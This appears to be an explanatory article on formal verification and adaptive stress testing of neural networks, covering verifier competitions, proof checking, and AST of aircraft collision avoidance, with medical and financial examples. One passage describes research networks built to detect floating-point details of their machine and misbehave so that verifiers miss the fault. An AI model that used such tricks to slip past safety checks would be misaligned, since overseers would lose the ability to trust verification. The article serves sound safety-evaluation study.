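# Formal verification and adaptive stress testing of AI in medicine and finance

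## What the two methods do and what their results mean

Formal verification and adaptive stress testing are two ways of checking a computer system before people depend on it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a neural network, the proof shows that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Adaptive stress testing (AST) simulates the system many times to search for the most likely way it can fail. Much of the early work on both methods was on software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and researchers have since applied them to medicine and finance.

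The literature is still fairly small. For their February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for experimental work from 2020 to mid-2025 and selected 46 studies. Among other gaps, they note that most of the methods cannot yet handle large models and that there are too few trials outside the laboratory.

### A network as a function

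A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. The inputs might be a patient's age, weight and recent blood-sugar readings, and the output might be a dose. The network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and after that the function no longer changes.

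The usual way to check such a function is to run it on a large collection of inputs and count the correct outputs. But the possible inputs are effectively infinite in number, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out, and a network that does well on a large sample can still go wrong on new inputs. An invented network with three ReLU units and one input x, between 0 and 1, shows how:

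f(x) = 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2000 · ReLU(x − 0.501) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.502)

The network's output is zero except when x is between 0.500 and 0.502, where it climbs to 1 and drops back. Suppose the output is a dose and anything above 0.5 is harmful. A tester who tries x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 runs 101 tests and sees a safe dose every time. These tests show that the dose is safe at those 101 inputs, but the network gives a harmful dose for every x between 0.5005 and 0.5015.

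### Properties and the three answers

Verification starts from a property (also called a specification), a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Liu and colleagues write it as an implication: if x is in a set X, then f(x) is in a set Y. For the toy network, X is every number from 0 to 1 and Y is every dose up to 0.5. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is outside Y. A single counterexample, such as x = 0.501 here, refutes the property.

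A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample, typically by computing limits on what each layer can produce instead of running inputs one at a time. It can return one of three answers. "Proved" means no input in X breaks the property. "Broken" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the program ran out of time or its limits were too loose to decide, so the property may or may not hold.

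A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a complete verifier as one that, for any network, either proves the property or finds a counterexample "in a finite amount of time". That time can be too long to wait, so even complete verifiers return "unknown" in practice. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one leaves some true properties unproved.

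In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual competition with thirteen verifiers and a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182 and gave no correct answer on the other 209. These figures describe the competition's problems, not networks in general. For example, one set of 60 problems deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

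The results also show that a verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound. Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and a newcomer gave 955, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a "broken" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" verdict is much harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to provide their proofs.

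Properties also differ greatly in how much they cover. Some cover every input in an operating range, such as every combination of age, weight and blood sugar that a clinic could plausibly see, while others cover only the neighbourhood of a single input. The standard example of the second kind is local robustness. The verifier takes one image that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount, called the perturbation radius. In the toy network, a verifier could easily prove that the dose stays safe for every x within 0.1 of 0.3, but that proof would not cover x = 0.501. A claim that a network is "verified robust" on 90 percent of its test images therefore means that the neighbourhoods of 90 percent of those particular images have a proof, and a new patient's scan would need its own.

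Even a proof over all inputs applies to an idealised network, because verifiers generally reason about exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order of operations, and then misbehave. None of the verifiers they tested caught this. Because the researchers designed these networks to fail, the experiment shows that an attacker can exploit the gap, but not that everyday rounding often invalidates a proof.

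### Searching for the likeliest failure

When a network sets doses or steers an aircraft, the response of the patient or aircraft becomes part of the network's next input. The controller and the patient, aircraft or market it acts on together form a closed loop. A proof about a closed loop has to cover both parts, and systems of that size are hard to verify exhaustively. AST uses simulation instead of proof.

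*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, AST, that searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances leading to a failure event. AST needs a simulator, a list of disturbances with their probabilities, and a definition of the failure event. The simulator moves the system and its surroundings forward one time step at a time, and AST can treat it as a black box. Disturbances might include wind, sensor noise or the actions of other pilots. The failure event might be two aircraft passing dangerously close or a patient's blood sugar falling too low. The search usually uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

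Probability matters because some failure is almost always possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, and engineers learn little from it. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading one time in 100, independently each time. A crash that needs three specific false readings has a probability of one in a million, and a crash that needs only two has a probability of one in 10,000. AST is designed to find the second crash because it is more likely. Its ranking of failures is only as good as the probabilities it uses, which are often guesses for rare disturbances.

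Finding the most likely failure also differs from estimating the overall probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate tasks, along with finding any failure at all. The most likely path to a crash may have a probability of one in 10,000, but if thousands of other paths lead to the same crash, the overall probability can be much higher.

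If AST finds a failure, engineers can replay and study the sequence of events that led to it. Whether the real system would fail in the same way depends on how faithful the simulator is. If AST finds no failure, the system may still have one. The search may have stopped too early or explored the wrong scenarios, or the failure may require a disturbance that the engineers didn't include. Lee and colleagues state that search methods of this kind generally cannot prove the absence of failures.

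### What random testing can establish

Plain random testing finds rare failures less efficiently than AST, but a run without failures does support a claim about the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The exact number of tests needed for that bound is 2,995, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems; a bound of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests, and 1 in 10 takes 29.

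*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3 percent.

In the toy network, the harmful stretch covers one thousandth of the range, so 3,000 tests drawn evenly at random would miss it about 5 percent of the time. The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, so it would not apply to a clinic that mostly sees inputs near 0.501. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats having enough independent tests and matching test inputs to real use as separate conditions. Three hundred questions in ten wordings each do not obviously count as 3,000 independent tests. AST runs do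 not count towards the total, because the search chooses its disturbances to cause failures.

A clean test, one that finds no failures, is weaker evidence of safety when failures are rarer. Kaur calculates how well a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, separates a given harm rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the result cuts the odds on it by a factor of nearly 14, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the result cuts them by less than a quarter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous answers over billions of requests. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about a million failures in a billion requests.

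| Result | What one may say | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over a set | Every input in the stated set gives an acceptable output | Inputs outside the set; rounding and software bugs; whether the property was the right one |
| Statistical guarantee | With the stated confidence, the property holds for at least the stated share of inputs from the stated distribution | Which inputs fail; any other distribution |
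| Failure found | The system, or its simulation, can fail in this way | How often it fails; what other failures exist |
| No failure found by a search | This search found none with the time it had | Whether failures exist, and how common they are |

### Why an average is not enough in medicine and finance

Hospitals and banks often care more about whether a property holds in every case than about average performance. For example, a hospital may want no emergency patient to wait two days, and a bank may want no loss to turn into a profit.

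*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Half were borderline cases, in which two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, and 96 percent of the responses to these were clinically acceptable. In two medical scenarios that clearly called for the emergency department, 33 of 64 responses told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead, and 28 of those 33 errors came from one scenario, an asthma attack. The tool made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, so the error rate of about one half does not apply to emergencies in general. The errors are still dangerous, and the 96 percent figure does not reflect them because it covers only the borderline cases.

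*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, on a different set of questions, about breathing problems. The model did much better, advising too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses. Four of those seven were among the 50 high-risk cases, so the errors were again concentrated among the patients at greatest risk, though the numbers are small.

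Accountants write a loss of 1,200 as "(1,200)", so a program that copies a financial document almost perfectly but drops the parentheses turns the loss into a gain. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 document-reading systems on 859 pages of financial documents in which experts had marked 9,481 facts. The best score for word overlap with the original was 98.84 percent, but accuracy on the marked facts ranged from 65.68 to 97.23 percent. One system, MinerU2.5, scored 95.71 percent on overlap and got 98.76 percent of the numbers right, but preserved only 54.05 percent of the currency symbols and units, such as "million" or "thousand".

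*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a separate error limit for each critical kind of field, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. The limit applies to the upper confidence bound on the error rate, which stays above zero even when a test finds no errors. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally, but MinerU2.5 would fail any sensible limit for currency units, whatever its average error rate.

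## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving limits on a small network

ACAS Xu is a system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes close. A prototype used 45 small neural networks to generate this advice. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the Reluplex verifier and tested it on these networks, which were about ten times as large as those that earlier verifiers could analyse. Researchers still use the networks to test new verifiers.

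Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (its weights and constants). The five inputs describe the two aircraft, including the distance between them and their speeds. The five outputs are scores for five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A natural safety requirement is that the system never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Written as a property, X is the ranges of distances, angles and speeds that fit this description, and Y is all sets of scores in which "no turn needed" is not the lowest.

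The original work used ten properties. Ladner and colleagues include them in the VNN-COMP competition, where they check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The property holds in 139 of these and has a counterexample in the other 47. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, took less than six seconds on each of the first 55. Newer hardware explains part of the speed-up, but the verification method also matters. On one problem, PyRAT took 2.1 seconds while another verifier, ACT, took 99.3 seconds on the same type of machine.

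Each of the 47 counterexamples is a situation in which the scores fall outside the stated limits, but the aircraft might still pass safely. A proved property covers only one piece of advice at one moment. A proof about the network alone cannot settle whether a whole series of turns keeps two aircraft apart, because that depends on the closed loop.

### Splitting a problem into cases

A network with two inputs is enough to show the basic method. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

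y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach is to track intervals. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too loose to decide the property, because one of the units is always zero and so they can never both reach 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

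Once a verifier has fixed which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the network is a set of linear equations. Looking for a counterexample then means looking for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, which the simplex method has solved well since the 1940s.

Reluplex extends the simplex method to networks with ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations step by step, and splits on a unit only when it has to. In the toy network, it would look for an input with y above 1.5. It might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and both units outputting 0.8, which satisfies the linear equations and gives y = 1.6. But a ReLU whose input is 0 must output 0. Raising x₁ to 0.8 repairs the first unit but makes the second unit's input −0.8, so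 its output must be 0 and y drops to 0.8. If such repairs keep failing, the program splits on one unit and finds that neither case has a solution. On many real problems it can leave most units unsplit, which made the ACAS Xu networks manageable.

### Why the general problem is hard

With 300 ReLUs, each on or off, a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one. But most of the patterns cannot occur, because the units share the same few inputs. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, which would allow about 10¹⁵ patterns if they were independent. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such boundaries can cut the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so the first layer has at most that many patterns. Later layers cut these pieces further, but having only five inputs still greatly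 reduces the number of possible patterns.

Still, nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also lead to fast methods for thousands of scheduling and logic problems, where researchers have looked for such methods for decades without finding any.

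The standard way to prove such a result is to turn a known hard problem into a network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU that does this, with a construction inspired by Reluplex. It starts from a logic puzzle: can one choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or d", holds? Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The network needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable, and one can build it like this:

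- For the clause "a or not b or d", compute ReLU(1 − t) with t = a + (1 − b) + d. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is zero when the clause holds and 1 when it fails.
- For each variable, compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it exposes inputs such as 0.5 that are neither true nor false.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these quantities zero. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input or prove that none exists could solve every puzzle of this kind.

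NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. The benchmark contains 100 of these puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them in 2026.

### Tighter limits from straight lines

Most of the progress since Reluplex has come from computing better limits before splitting. The main tool is linear relaxation, which encloses the bent graph of a ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

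αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the toy network l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, and

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no splitting. The lines preserve the dependence of both units on x₁ and x₂, which intervals lose by reducing each unit to a pair of numbers. Bound propagation applies the same idea layer by layer through a deep network to obtain limits on the output in terms of the inputs.

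Sometimes the lines are still too loose. Consider a slightly different network:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its output never exceeds 1. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.2. Intervals again give a limit of 2. The lines give y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which can be as large as 1.5, so the property remains undecided. Branch and bound now splits on one unit and recomputes the limits in each case:

- If the first unit is off, only the second contributes, and its upper line gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1. This case is finished, and the verifier never has to split on the second unit here.
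- If the first unit is on, the limit is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The verifier splits again. With the second unit off, y = x₁ − x₂, at most 1. With it on, y = 2x₁ − 1, also at most 1.

Checking the property takes three cases instead of four. The reduction is trivial here, but in a network with hundreds of units, one good limit near the top of the tree can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

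The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors, which can handle many cases in parallel. The α refers to tuning the slopes of the lower lines to get the tightest bounds, and the β refers to including the conditions of each split in the bound calculation.

Proving a true property usually takes branch and bound, although a quick search is often enough to refute a false one. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never splits. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27 percent as many.

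### What verifiers could do in 2026

Seven verifiers completed the competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen did in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of those problems, 1,080, concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. It settled 91 percent of the rest.

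The official ranking gives each of the 24 benchmarks equal weight, so the sentence classifiers do not dominate it. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Five of the benchmarks show how the size of a network relates to what verifiers prove about it:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What each property covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
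|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state of the system within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
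| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one image, from a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The result in the last row is easy to overrate because it covers only 18 properties, each concerning a single photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change. Others allow every pixel to change, but the benchmark's description does not give the size of the change. If it is very small, nearly all of the ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier has few left to split. The result shows that verifiers can process a network of this size, but not that they could prove anything as broad about it as they can about ACAS Xu.

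The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tried it as a predictor and dropped it because it failed to separate easy large networks from hard small ones. More useful measures included the share of units that could be either on or off within the input set, and the number of input directions that strongly affect the output. They also built networks whose first layers send the whole input set to a single point, so the later layers are constant over that set, however large they are. α,β-CROWN proved all five of these networks robust in an average of 3.6 seconds.

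Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. Those in the table have only two or three layers, because the benchmark's designers shrank them to make them feasible to verify, and they label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, and even so α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems. A different benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them built with transformers. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems on these generators, but the generators have only five inputs.

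Verifiers sometimes fail to prove a property of a network because the property is false. One benchmark contains three traffic-sign classifiers, two of which recognise more than 95 percent of German signs. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

Even networks designed for verification can take too long to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that favours provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing. The most timeouts, 1,433, came from a wide network with a perturbation radius of 2/255. This network labels 85.37 percent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60.28 percent robust. If every timed-out property were true, the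 share would be 74.61 percent, so about 14 percent of the images remain undecided. The two networks trained for a larger radius of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts, about 1.3 percent, but they label only about 57 percent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved only about 35 percent robust.

### When the verifier is wrong

The 2026 competition recorded 94 faulty answers for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for a verifier called nnenum, in addition to the newcomer's 955. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 on the small sentence classifiers, so errors are not confined to huge networks. The published count combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so readers cannot tell from it how many false properties these verifiers reported as proved.

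The count may also miss false proofs, because the organisers have no answer key for most problems. If one verifier reports "proved" and another "broken", the second has to produce a valid counterexample. A verifier therefore loses points for a false proof only if a rival finds a counterexample, and otherwise gets full points.

The verifier SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox declared 115 properties proved, and all 115 verdicts counted as correct. They probably are correct, but SobolBox did not prove the properties. Two other verifiers, NNV and its successor n2v, include a method for large networks that gives only statistical guarantees.

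The scores on the transformer benchmark are also hard to interpret. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported "proved" on all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks, and the competition offers no way to tell whether all 200 of its verdicts here are right.

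Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing networks for which they know the answer in advance. One group of networks contains paired units, much like those in the first toy network. As the input of one unit rises, the input of the other falls, and the two inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one unit must be on. A verifier that treats the units separately has to allow for both being off, which makes its limits too loose. With ten minutes per problem, PyRAT proved all 14 of these networks robust, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six, a verifier called Marabou two, and nnenum none.

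The correct answer to all 225 problems in the full test was "proved". Marabou wrongly reported "broken" five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such mistakes but left 32 and 65 problems undecided, respectively. For 22 problems, the supposedly known answer rests on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which is weaker than a proof.

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to rounding. For some small networks, they calculated the exact size of the smallest change that alters the label, then set the perturbation radius to 99.9 percent of it. Several verifiers reported counterexamples even though none existed. The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output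 violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its counterexample does not count against a rival that reported "proved".

The most serious error they found was a logic bug, not a rounding error. An image classifier is not robust if a small change to an image can make it give a wrong label, so a verifier may check each wrong label in turn. One well-known verifier did this but kept only the result for the last label. If a change could turn a 3 into a 5 but not into a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it reported "proved". The developers have since fixed the bug. It appeared only with certain settings and kinds of property, which helps explain why it went unnoticed.

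Rounding in the deployed network is a separate difficulty. Szász and colleagues planted faults and report that every verifier missed the two hardest. All of the verifiers caught the simplest fault, but only because they happened to add numbers in an order that exposed it.

One response is to verify the program code that computes the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3 percent were wrong. The verifier CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms, but never reported an unsafe program as safe. For now, verifying the code takes too much computation to replace the specialised verifiers.

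### Proofs that another program can check

Whether a verifier's code can be trusted matters more now that AI can write it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines bound propagation, linear programming and its own branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no faulty answers. An older verifier from Bak's group, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, but they run every entry on the same public problems and anyone can inspect the results.

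Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it works well on these benchmarks, but it cannot rule out a bug like the one with the last label. Neither can the record of a verifier written by hand. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) say in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct as a whole. Instead, a verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

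The proof follows the verifier's case splits. For the first toy network it has two branches, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. In the first branch, a counterexample would have to satisfy four conditions together:

- y = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ ≤ 1
- x₂ ≥ 0
- y > 1.5

The first three give y ≤ 1, which contradicts the fourth. In general, the verifier supplies a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up, and confirms that the limits on the variables make the result impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker also confirms that the branches cover every case. It doesn't have to search, so its code can be short, and it can calculate with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

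The main obstacle is the size of the proofs, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Verifiers also derive many intermediate facts, such as that a ReLU's input is at most 5 if its output is at most 5. Each fact needs its own proof, and verifiers store many that turn out to be irrelevant. Isac and colleagues trace backwards from each contradiction to find which facts it depends on, then delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

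These savings make checkable proofs more practical, but in 2025 only a few research efforts had produced verifiers that output them. Requiring a proof would have caught the bug with the last label, because the verifier could not have produced a contradiction for the label that could change. It would not have caught the faults that Szász and colleagues planted, because the proof still describes a network that computes with exact numbers.

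## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the likeliest failure

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of systems. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, has done the same job for decades. Lee and colleagues used AST to test prototypes of ACAS Xa for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In September 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

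The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can prevent all of these, because sensors are imprecise, pilots take several seconds to respond, and a system that warned early enough for every case would give far too many false alarms. Over nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, the near-collision rate was about 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. But engineers can't tell from these rates what the remaining cases look like or which of them are likely enough to be worth fixing.

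### Scoring a path by its probability

AST simulates a whole encounter, with both aircraft, their pilots and their collision-avoidance systems. Call the state of the simulation at time step t sₜ and the disturbance at that step xₜ. The disturbance model gives p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability density of the disturbance in that state. If the encounter ends at step T, AST looks for the disturbances that

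maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), subject to s_T being a failure.

In an invented example, a random push moves an aircraft off course at each of four time steps. The pushes are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The aircraft fails if the four pushes add up to 6 or more, or if any single push reaches 4.

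The logarithm of the standard normal density is −x²/2 plus a constant, which can be left out because it adds the same amount to every four-step path. A path with one push of 4 and three of zero therefore scores −8, and a path with four pushes of 1.5 scores 4 × (−1.125) = −4.5. The difference is 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so the second path is about 33 times as likely as the first.

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Lee and colleagues describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a learner chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In AST the learner plays the opponent and its actions are the disturbances. ACAS X is part of the simulator and does not learn anything. The reward has three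 parts:

- At each step before the end, the learner receives log p(x | s), so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus of zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount that depends on the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing. For aircraft, this is their distance at the closest point.

The last penalty has to be large. In the example, let the bonus be zero and the miss distance be the amount by which the total push falls short of 6:

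| Four pushes | Outcome | Score if the penalty is the miss distance | Score if the penalty is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No failure, 6 short | −6 | −6,000 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | No failure, 2 short | −4 | −2,002 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | Failure | −8 | −8 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | Failure | −4.5 | −4.5 |

With the small penalty, a safe flight scores best, so the search would return it. Both failures score better than every safe flight under the large penalty, and the likelier failure scores best. The miss distance also guides the search before it finds any failure, because pushes of 1 score better than pushes of 0.

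### Controlling a simulator through its random numbers

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the search could not read or set the software's internal state. Lee and colleagues instead controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, which are numbers that determine the random values it produces. Because the same list of seeds always reproduces the same flight, the list can stand in for the hidden state, and the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

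The simulator needs only three functions: reset, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, it returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

Lee and colleagues chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures from repeated simulations. Each branch is a seed. At a point s that the program has visited before, it usually follows the seed x with the highest value of

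Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Here Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N(s) is the number of visits to the point, N(s, x) is the number of times the program chose the seed there, and c sets how much to explore. The first term is larger for seeds that have worked well, and the second is larger for seeds the program has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new point, it completes the flight with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

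There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the program adds branches slowly. With the settings in the ACAS X experiments, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches. The program keeps the highest-scoring flight it has found, and engineers can replay it from its seeds.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model based on US radar data, then simulated 2,000 flights from each. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following vertical advice. Sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed the advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

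The search found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 starting situations. For the other 82, nobody can tell whether no near-collision was possible or the search missed it. The near-collisions included several recognisable kinds:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude after the advice but before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft.
- One aircraft turned unusually fast, sometimes while the other was descending steeply, which left little time to react.
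- A pilot first flew hard in the direction opposite to the advice, then complied.
- Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other.

Most near-collisions had more than one cause. Lee and colleagues considered many of the manoeuvres very unlikely in real flight.

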